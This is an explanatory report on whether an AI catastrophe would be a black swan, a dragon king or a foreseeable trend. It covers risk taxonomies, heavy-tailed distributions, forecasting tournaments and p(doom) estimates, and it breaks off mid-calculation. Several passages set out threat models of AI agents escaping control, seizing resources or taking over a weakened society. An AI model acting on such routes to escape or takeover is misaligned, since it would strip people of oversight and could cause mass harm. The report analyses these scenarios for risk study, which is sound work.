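# Whether catastrophic AI outcomes are black swans, dragon kings or foreseeable trends

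## What black swans, dragon kings and trends are

People who agree that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm still disagree about what sort of event a disaster would be. Some expect a black swan, a surprise that no forecast would have contained. Others expect a dragon king, an extreme event with its own runaway mechanism, which someone monitoring that mechanism might see coming. A third group expects trouble to follow roughly from trends that researchers already measure, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. General resilience is the natural response to an event nobody can foresee, while monitoring is useful against a runaway process, and planners can set dates if the trend is steady. Both terms come from the study of financial crashes, earthquakes and other extremes, where they have narrower meanings than in everyday talk about AI.

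### Catastrophes, frontier models and agents

In this report, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI, with extinction as the extreme case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes that worry experts: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Other definitions use different thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allow an eventual recovery.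 Forecasters can draw on many past industrial accidents for the Californian threshold but have almost no precedents for the higher one.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Senate Bill 53 uses training compute of more than 10^26 operations as a proxy for this, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, with no fixed threshold. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, acting on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or using websites) with little or no human oversight. This definition follows the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

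### Black swans and grey swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularized the term in the book *The Black Swan* (2007). Europeans took all swans to be white until they reached Australia, where a single bird overturned a rule that millions of sightings had supported. The book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, gives a black swan three marks:

- It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility.
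- It has an extreme impact, which may be good or bad.
- After it has happened, people devise explanations that make it look predictable.

Taleb's examples include the war that began in 1914, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet.

Taleb argues that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer's expectations. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, who had planned them, so the label means little without saying whose expectations it refers to. Surprise can also help cause the event. Taleb argues that if the authorities had thought such an attack reasonably likely on September 10, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would have failed. A good warning can therefore look like a false alarm because it prevented the event. Taleb advises putting less effort into improving predictions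 and more into surviving their errors.

The hindsight mark makes it easy to misjudge an AI disaster afterwards. Old warnings will be easy to find because people have written so many, and they will seem more convincing than they did before the disaster. A fair test has to use the record as it stood beforehand, including warnings about events that never happened.

A grey swan is a high-impact event that people know is possible but understand too poorly to give a reliable probability. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) distinguish grey swans from black swans by how experts' models change afterwards. Experts keep their models after a grey swan and adjust the numbers in them, but a black swan shows that the models were missing or badly wrong, so experts have to build new ones. After that, the next event of the same kind can only be a grey swan. Barth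 and Schreft also define a white swan as a rare event that experts understand well enough to estimate its probability.

They also find a contradiction in the popular idea of a black swan as both rare and unpredictable. Calling an event rare places it in a probability distribution, which requires a roughly correct model of its causes. An event outside the model has no place in that distribution, so it can't be called rare. This is a sound objection to the habit of calling AI catastrophe a black swan and then quoting a small percentage for it.

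Barth and Schreft's taxonomy does not end the arguments over classification. Commentators have called the COVID-19 pandemic a black, grey and white swan. Barth and Schreft list it as black, while Taleb chose white because a pandemic was certain to come sooner or later. Much of this disagreement comes from how narrowly people describe the event. Some pandemic was expected, but this one, with its worldwide shutdowns, was much less expected. AI raises the same difficulty. "Some AI catastrophe" cannot be a black swan for anyone who has read the literature, which describes many, but a particular route to one still could be. Under Barth and Schreft's definition, even an event that somebody once imagined can be a black swan if people had badly misunderstood what it would mean.

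### Heavy tails

How surprising an enormous event should be depends on how quickly probability falls as size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls slowly, so very large events are common enough to dominate the total. The standard case is the power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower exponent α means a heavier tail.

Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, an event that exceeds a given size in the tail has about a 3% chance (10^(−1.5)) of exceeding ten times that size. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) stresses that this ratio is the same from any starting point in the tail. If deaths in some kind of accident followed this law, about 3% of accidents that killed more than 1,000 people would kill more than 10,000, and about 3% of those would kill more than 100,000.

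The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail and describes human height fairly well. About one case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average. A case more than twenty standard deviations above it is less likely by a factor of about 10^87, so in practice it never happens. *Instability and Information* (2015) compares two random series with the same variance, one drawn from a bell curve and one from a power law. A few dozen draws from the bell curve are enough to show the range of likely values, while the power-law series keeps producing extremes far beyond all earlier values. A long record without extreme events is therefore good evidence of safety only if the tail is thin.

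Real exponents vary widely. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) collects estimates of about 3 for daily movements of a US stock index, 0.7 for the number of victims in thefts of personal data and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. An event ten times larger is 0.1% as likely at an exponent of 3 and about 40% as likely at an exponent of 0.4.

Nobody can fit such an exponent to AI catastrophes because none has occurred, but smaller losses offer a hint. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones grow more costly, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers do little about extreme risks, and that an insurer selling more policies would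 then increase its exposure to disaster faster than its premium income. This forecast is conditional, and lawsuits are weak evidence about events that would cause mass death.

Giant events are no longer black swans to a forecaster who has fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, because the model already includes them. But the forecaster still cannot use the distribution to tell which event will be the next giant one. If large and small events come from the same process, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one and keeps going, so its beginning does not show how large it will become.

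### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who works on financial crashes, disputes that last step. His *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon kings as a direct rebuttal of the claim that extremes arrive without any prior signature. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, call the definition both quantitative and mechanistic. A dragon king is an outlier even against a heavy tail, larger than the power law for smaller events would predict, and it is generated by a separate mechanism, some kind of amplification that is not fully at work in the other events. "King" refers to its size, by analogy with monarchs whose fortunes exceed what the distribution of their subjects' wealth would predict, and "dragon" refers to its being a different kind of animal.

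Paris is an example of a dragon king. French city sizes follow a power law, but Paris is several times larger than the law predicts. Sornette attributes the excess to centuries of centralized government that fed the capital's growth. This is positive feedback, in which a process is strengthened by its own results. Dragon kings can also arise from a tipping point, a threshold past which a small push produces a large change, or from a phase transition, in which the whole system reorganizes, as water does when it freezes.

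An epilepsy experiment by Osorio and colleagues, which Sornette describes, provides the clearest evidence that a change of mechanism can create a new class of extremes. The researchers gave rats a drug that strengthens the coupling between nerve cells. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In nineteen rats on the highest tolerable doses, most seizures still fit a power law, but an extra group of large ones, absent at low doses, clustered around a typical size.

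The separate mechanism also gives a reason to think that dragon kings are partly predictable. An amplifying process has to build up before it produces an extreme event, and the build-up may be measurable. In carbon-composite pressure tanks for rockets, existing damage makes further damage more likely, and the cracking grows louder at an accelerating rate as the load rises. Engineers can fit a curve to that acceleration to estimate when the tank will burst, which, according to Sornette, the European aerospace industry does routinely. More generally, Sornette writes in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that systems near a threshold recover more slowly from shocks, their parts move more in step and their fluctuations grow. These signals show that a shift is approaching, but not when it will happen.

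This may not carry over well to AI. Engineers can burst many tanks to learn what the noise means, but researchers can't repeatedly test a civilization to destruction. Sornette and Ouillon describe the field as delicate and short of data. The outlier part of the definition can also mislead. Some seismologists found an excess of very large earthquakes along individual faults in California, but others replied that the excess disappeared when they stopped dividing the data by fault. The problem is more basic with AI because there are no past catastrophes for a new one to stand out from, so until one happens, researchers can look only for the mechanism.

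### The trend reading

On the trend reading, an AI catastrophe would follow from measured, fairly smooth growth in what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. It would need no unusual mechanism, and people could foresee it by plotting a capability over time, extending the line, and asking what becomes possible at a given level.

The best-known AI trend is growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the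 older pace and about tenfold at the newer one. Even when a trend stays smooth, its slope can change enough to make a forecast badly wrong.

Predicting catastrophe from a capability curve also requires an account of how capability leads to harm, and people who accept the same curves give different accounts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that smooth progress is evidence against an explosive take-off, because performance has improved with computing power and data along regular power laws, over more than six orders of magnitude and with no sudden jump. But these power laws describe model performance, and damage need not follow the same pattern. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, works out mathematically how small random changes near a threshold can set off sudden jumps and heavy-tailed damage. A smooth trend could carry an AI system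 to such a threshold, though whether any system is near one is a separate, empirical question.

### What each reading commits its holder to

| Reading | What it claims about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | The catastrophe would come by a route that the observer's models leave out. | Forecasts from before the event that describe the route and give it a serious probability. |
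| Dragon king | A self-reinforcing process would push harm far beyond ordinary AI incidents, with measurable signs as it built up. | Measurements in which the supposed feedback fades out, or a catastrophe with the same causes as small incidents. |
| Trend | Capability and use would grow along measured curves to a level at which catastrophe becomes likely. | A break in the curves, a catastrophe from a capability nobody was measuring, or a long period above the stated level without the harm. |

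The usual candidate for the feedback behind a dragon king is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) looks for the feedback in human institutions instead.

The black swan reading is the hardest of the three to test in advance. Barth and Schreft hold that people can classify a previously unknown event only after it has happened, so nobody can show that a particular future event is a black swan. A defender of this reading can argue only that AI is the kind of system in which such events are likely. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, goes further and calls them inevitable in complex AI systems. It defines a black swan as a large gap between how well a plan performs in the AI system's model of the world and how well it performs in reality, because the model left out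 some severe situation. This definition is precise, but it also covers events too small to be catastrophes in the sense used here. A warehouse robot's plan could have such a gap, so the gaps could be inevitable without a catastrophe being inevitable.

An outcome can also fit all three descriptions, because "black swan" refers to what an observer expected, "dragon king" to how the event came about, and "trend" to what the earlier measurements looked like. Suppose that time horizons lengthen steadily until AI agents can run most of a laboratory's research, and that each advance then speeds up the next until people lose control. The steady lengthening would be a trend, and the self-reinforcing last stage would be a dragon king. The outcome would still be a black swan to a government that had followed neither.

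## Stating which catastrophe is meant and who would be surprised

Whether an event counts as a black swan depends on the observer and on how narrowly people describe the event, so judging an AI scenario starts with a precise description. A usable description states the harm, how it would come about and by when. It also separates whether the event will happen from when and how, because people can foresee one of these and still be surprised by another.

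### Whether, when and how

The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico shows why the questions need separate answers. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry guide to risk, treats a blowout as an obvious event for any risk analysis to include. The surprise was the combination of failures that led to this one. People misjudged pressure test results and missed data showing that fluid was entering the well. Equipment then failed to divert the gas, and the valve meant to cut the pipe and seal the well did not seal it.

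Describing a catastrophe more broadly can make it much more probable. In one of the guide's examples, an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on a particular installation. Across 100 such installations the probability is about 1 in 100, so the event is much less surprising somewhere in the industry than on any given rig. Similarly, someone can reasonably doubt that a particular laboratory will lose control of its agents next year and still expect that some laboratory eventually will.

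### The turkey and the farmer

Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, uses the example of a turkey to show that whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer. A farmer feeds the turkey every day for 1,000 days, then kills it on day 1,001 for Thanksgiving. This surprises the turkey but not the farmer, who knew the date in advance. Each meal strengthens the turkey's evidence that people care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the day it dies. Under a standard rule, the chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which after 1,000 meals is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

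To correct its mistake, the turkey needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, and more meals would not have told it that. Taleb had bankers and economists in mind, and mentions a friend who bought risky mortgage loans because 30 years of history showed the trade to be safe. Likewise, a long run of harmless AI use supports a forecast of further harmless use only if whatever has kept AI harmless so far, such as limited capability, stays in place.

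*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* concludes that an objective probability model of black swans is impossible, because people have different and incomplete information. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) argues the opposite and proposes a numerical measure of "Blackness" for events whose sizes follow a power law. The score depends on how far a new event exceeds the largest one on record, and on how well the earlier events had sampled the distribution. When wars are measured by the share of the world's population killed, the First World War scores as a black swan and the Second World War as a grey swan. The 1987 market crash also scores as a grey swan, though Taleb counts it as black.

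This measure is useful for comparing events on one scale, but it still depends on what an observer knows. It describes how surprised a statistician would be if they knew the sizes of past events but nothing about their causes. It also requires a record of past sizes, which does not exist for AI catastrophes.

Several groups could be in the turkey's position with AI. Most of the public knows AI through everyday products, governments rely heavily on what developers tell them, and forecasters work mainly from published measurements. Developers can study unreleased models and internal incidents, so their position is closest to the farmer's. But unlike the farmer, who chooses when the turkey dies, developers don't choose when they lose control of an AI. If people deliberately misuse AI, the attackers are in the farmer's position. If AI agents escape control, nobody may be in that position, unless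 the agents planned the escape.

Inside knowledge does not settle the matter either. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A listener who accepts such a warning would expect a catastrophe without knowing how it would happen. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on a risk council at the AI company OpenAI, dismisses the scenarios as science fiction. Either of them could be surprised, Guerrero-Saade by a real danger he ignored or Coxon by a different danger from the one he prepared for.

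### Unknown to everyone, unknown to the analyst, or dismissed

An observer can fail to expect an event for different reasons. The risk researcher Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three kinds of black swan because they call for different measures:

- Unknown unknowns, which nobody knows about.
- Unknown knowns, which other people know about but the analyst does not.
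- Events that the analyst has considered but judged too improbable to happen.

The oil industry guide, to which Aven contributed, gives the example of John, who drinks from the same water container every day until one day it holds poison. If John had never thought of this but others knew it could happen, the poison was an unknown known. If an analyst had listed the poison and then ruled it out on physical grounds, it was a dismissed event. The same poison could therefore belong in either category, depending on what the analyst did beforehand.

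No AI scenario that someone has already published can be an unknown unknown, though people may still expect some surprise of that kind. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, offer a proof that events a given observer cannot imagine must occur. They assume that at least one event occurs that is so bad that the observer cannot imagine anything worse, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one occurs too. The second assumption is the weak point, since extinction sets an upper limit on human deaths. Their more modest observation that an observer can expect a black swan, and prepare for one, without being able to describe it holds up better.

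Dismissing an event is different from giving it a well-supported low probability. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association uses "perfect storm" for a rare combination of familiar conditions whose probability experts can calculate, such as an extreme wave at sea. Engineers who accept a small risk of such a wave have not overlooked it. Dismissal is more dangerous when the evidence is thin. Until about 1960, experts believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to confirm this, but the experimenters had used too little gas. AI safety tests could mislead in the same way if testers try a few agents for a few hours and developers then run thousands for weeks.

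Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, analyze a similar mistake mathematically. They argue that misperception can produce black swans even in an unchanging environment, whereas many researchers assume that black swans come from a changing one. Their model compares the real world with a person's distorted picture of it, in which both the probabilities and the rewards of actions can be wrong. They define a black swan as a pairing of a situation and an action that the person thinks can never occur, though it has a small real probability, and whose payoff the person overestimates.

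In a one-step decision, the distorted picture still leads to the best choice because it keeps the rewards in the right order. With three possible states and two steps, it can lead to a worse choice. Much as with the turkey, longer experience does not necessarily help, because the person's estimates converge on the distorted picture rather than on reality.

Lee and colleagues' main real-world example, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, is less convincing. They argue that only investors' perceptions changed during the bank's last 72 hours. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so losing that confidence was a real change in its circumstances. They also show that any black swan fits their category over a short enough interval, which makes "unchanging" a weaker condition than it sounds. The argument still matters for AI because it means that a model already in wide use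 could cause a disaster without any new capability, through a failure people had wrongly ruled out. Capability curves would not predict such a disaster.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The speed of a catastrophe also influences which label people choose. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to extinction or irreversible collapse. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by AI far more capable than people. The usual example is a system that takes over the world's resources to pursue its goal of making paper clips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

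Her example of accumulation is set in 2035. Convincing fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unstable automated markets have already damaged trust and security. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts crash the markets. Divided societies fail to agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The suddenness of a catastrophe is a poor guide to its predictability, although decisive catastrophes seem to invite the black swan label and accumulative ones the trend label. In Kasirzadeh's account, both routes involve feedback. On the decisive route, an AI system's gains help it make further gains, possibly through recursive self-improvement. Someone measuring that process might see a dragon king coming. On the accumulative route, changes in markets, politics and security reinforce one another. Researchers could chart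 each kind of harm and still miss when the harms combine, or the shock that sets off the collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that these combined effects are too complex to predict. She replies that a model that includes the complexity is more realistic, and she proposes computer simulations to refine it. Her reply is a good reason to study how the harms interact, but it does not show that anyone could forecast the collapse, and she acknowledges that early warning signals are still an open question. She also calls her scenario a "perfect storm", but it is closer to Deepwater Horizon than to what the oil industry means by that term, because nobody has the data to calculate how often such a combination would occur.

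*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar case without assuming that any single AI system or group dominates the world at the start. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that together they could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The total could amount to an existential catastrophe, which for Bales includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship as well as extinction.

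Most of the argument rests on the interaction between harms. Bales suggests that some of them would reduce society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people who could shelter from the damage would have less reason to stop it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong.

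A weakened society might let a few people take lasting control, hand over more and more decisions to competing AI systems, or fail to resist an AI takeover it could otherwise have stopped. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, but notes that interactions can also reduce harm, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. His argument describes a route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

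A polycrisis could also surprise an analyst who had forecast every harm correctly but studied each one separately. The polycrisis would be an unknown known in Aven's terms if specialists in other fields understood the links between harms that the analyst had missed. It would also be a dragon king if the harms amplified one another strongly enough to produce damage of a different order.

### A worked example: an AI-assisted pandemic

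Suppose that before the end of 2035, a small group uses an AI model to help it create and release a pathogen that kills more than a million people. Experts already discuss this scenario. ABC News reports that researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, described an engineered pathogen attack in 2025, with people rather than AI carrying it out. It also reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research on making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, though such work can also serve vaccine development.

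The table gives plausible answers for three observers, assuming that the group keeps its plan secret.

| Question | A member of the public who has not followed the subject | The developer of the AI model | The attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Surprised: the idea was unfamiliar or sounded like science fiction. | Not surprised that it was possible: the developer already blocked such requests. | Not surprised, though the attack could have failed. |
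| When | Surprised. | Surprised, unless monitoring revealed the preparations. | Not surprised by the release date, but unsure how fast the disease would spread. |
| How | Surprised. | Partly surprised: the developer knew the general route, but not the group or how it would get past the safeguards. | Not surprised by the method. |

The pandemic is a black swan for the member of the public and a grey swan for the developer, who knew of the danger but had no reliable probability for it. If the developer had trusted its safeguards enough to rule the attack out, the pandemic would be a black swan for the developer too, of the dismissed kind. If the event were instead an unplanned escape by AI agents, there would be no attackers' column, and the developer might be nearly as surprised as the public.

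Either of the other two labels, dragon king or foreseeable trend, could also apply. The epidemic would be a dragon king only if some mechanism absent from ordinary outbreaks made it far larger than they are. Contagion alone would not be enough, because every epidemic grows by positive feedback, as each case can cause more cases. The trend label would fit if measured growth in AI models' biological skills had made such an attack likely by 2035.

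Some disputes over these labels are only about description. One person may call the pandemic a black swan because nobody outside the group could have known the date or the method, while another calls it foreseeable because experts had warned of such attacks for years. They are answering different questions and may agree on every cell of the table. They can check by fixing the event, the deadline and the observer, then answering all three questions. If their answers match, they disagree only about the word. But they may still differ over whether the safeguards would hold or whether one harm would amplify another, which is a factual disagreement that evidence could help settle.

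## Deciding whether the catastrophe can be given a probability

Once someone has stated the harm, the route and the deadline, the next questions are how likely the scenario is and whether that likelihood can be given a number. Public estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, vary widely. Axios lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess. The estimates may differ partly because "doom" means extinction to some people and a loss of control to others.

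### The case that no usable probability exists

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on these numbers. They accept forecasting as an academic activity but object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly released AI models, because the people affected deserve an explanation that forecasters can't give. They argue that a probability can be defended to a skeptic only with past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

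Past cases help in estimating a probability only if they resemble the event. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to match to past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns: whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, and whether people would lose control of it.

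A good theory can make up for a lack of cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are about technical progress and government. Even the asteroid method assumes that large events lie on the same curve as small ones. If an AI catastrophe would be a dragon king, with a mechanism absent from ordinary AI incidents, extrapolating from those incidents would give the wrong probability no matter how many incidents researchers collected.

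That leaves judgment, and the most thorough attempt to collect expert judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on questions that resolve within about two years. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over several stages, and they could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The organizers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

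| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. That comparison gives the widest gap. The experts' median of 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, though even that difference could justify very different policies. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.1%, a difference of less than a factor of six.

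Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would be around to hold them to a forecast for 2100. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

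Estimates of extinction risk also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited the full study on both points. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the typical estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

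### Whether a track record can show whom to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if forecasters can't justify their probabilities for rare events, a government can't rely on their track records instead. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overestimates a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

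F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They would each need about a trillion under the Brier rule, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those. Averaged over all questions, F's expected lead is around 0.01² under the logarithmic rule and 0.01³ under the Brier rule, while luck moves the scores far more. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, which gives 1/0.01⁴ and 1/0.01⁶.

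These totals depend on F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A large tournament on rare events could therefore show that a forecaster habitually overestimates them, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the habit undetectable. Their broader point still holds, because skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI extinction. In the tournament already held, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the questions that have since resolved, and both underestimated AI progress, so these early results don't show which group forecasts better.

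### Whether AGI itself would be a black swan

A broader argument is that the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would be a black swan. On this view AGI would be a one-off breakthrough, which past trends predict badly. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away. Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build or what form it will take, so forecasts of when it will arrive should have very wide margins of error. Detailed stories about what happens after AGI deserve less belief than they tend to get, because each added detail makes a story less probable.

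The advice about margins and stories is sound, but the black swan label fits AGI poorly. Companies are openly trying to build AGI and forecasters publish dates for it, so for anyone following the field its arrival would be closer to a grey swan in Barth and Schreft's sense. AGI could still be a black swan if it turned out to be very different from what people's models describe. A surprising arrival would not by itself mean a catastrophe.

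In the works discussed above, Taleb warns against trusting probabilities drawn from short records of rare events, but he doesn't say whether AI could cause extinction. People often cite him in arguments about AI, but they are inferring that his warning applies to it. The warning counts against confident reassurance as much as against confident predictions of doom.

### The case for using numbers anyway

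Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still judge how likely outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a prediction that also lacks a reference class. Words such as "negligible" and "very unlikely" express probabilities too, and listeners vary widely in how they interpret them.

The probabilities a person gives to different events also have to be consistent with one another. If a skeptic gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million and an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day a chance of 1%, then after such an attack the skeptic can't consistently raise the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, because the chance of both events happening can't exceed one in a million. A worried forecaster who gave catastrophe 10% and the attack 80% could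 go no higher than 12.5%. Anyone whose estimate would rise well above their limit after an attack has learned that their original number was wrong. This check works even if nobody can ever verify the forecast of catastrophe.

Forecasts can also be useful for one-off events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, about two weeks before the invasion. News commentary in those weeks was divided on whether Russia would invade. But invasions have many more precedents than AI extinction, and the outcome was known within months, so the example is better evidence that forecasts of war are useful than that estimates of p(doom) are.

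A stronger reply is that an unreliable estimate of a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Even if experts can't defend an estimate of 10%, they would still need evidence to defend one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasts may be too high, such as worried people being more likely to enter the field. They set aside reasons why forecasts may be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But deciding who should have to justify a policy doesn't settle how large the risk is.

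*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgment, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything for which someone could imagine a big enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answer relies on the disputed numbers.

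Giving a number can still mislead people about how much anyone knows. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculated probabilities and thresholds were very widespread. They argue that such figures appear objective in a way that scenarios described in words do not, and that this gives authority to the people who produce the figures. A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing the reasoning and assumptions behind the figure.

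### What four years without a catastrophe can show

ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI models to a mass public, appeared in November 2022. The four years since then have passed without an AI catastrophe, which sounds reassuring. To see how much it proves, suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same each year, p, and that the years are independent. The chance of four clean years is then (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest annual rate that the record can't exclude at the 95% level:

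p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

An annual risk of 53% would therefore still produce a record like this one about one time in 20. Few people believe the risk is that high, but the record alone doesn't rule it out. The record also barely helps to distinguish between the values that people do argue about. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96% if the annual risk is 1%, and 66% if it is 10%. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

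Other standard formulas give very different answers from the same record. Dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of years gives a rate of zero. After four years without a catastrophe, the rule that made Taleb's turkey confident, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a 5/6 chance that the fifth will also pass without one, and so a 17% chance of catastrophe. The answer ranges from 0% to 17% depending on the formula, so the data contribute very little to it.

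The calculation also assumes constant conditions, but the AI agents of late 2026 can do much more than the chatbots of 2022. If only the most recent year is comparable, the upper limit rises to 95%. Extinction poses a further problem, because no one could have survived to observe a record that included it.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

Very low estimates need a different check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

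P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only the first term on the right, the risk if its argument is correct. Suppose an AI developer calculates that its safeguards leave a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model helps cause a pandemic. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

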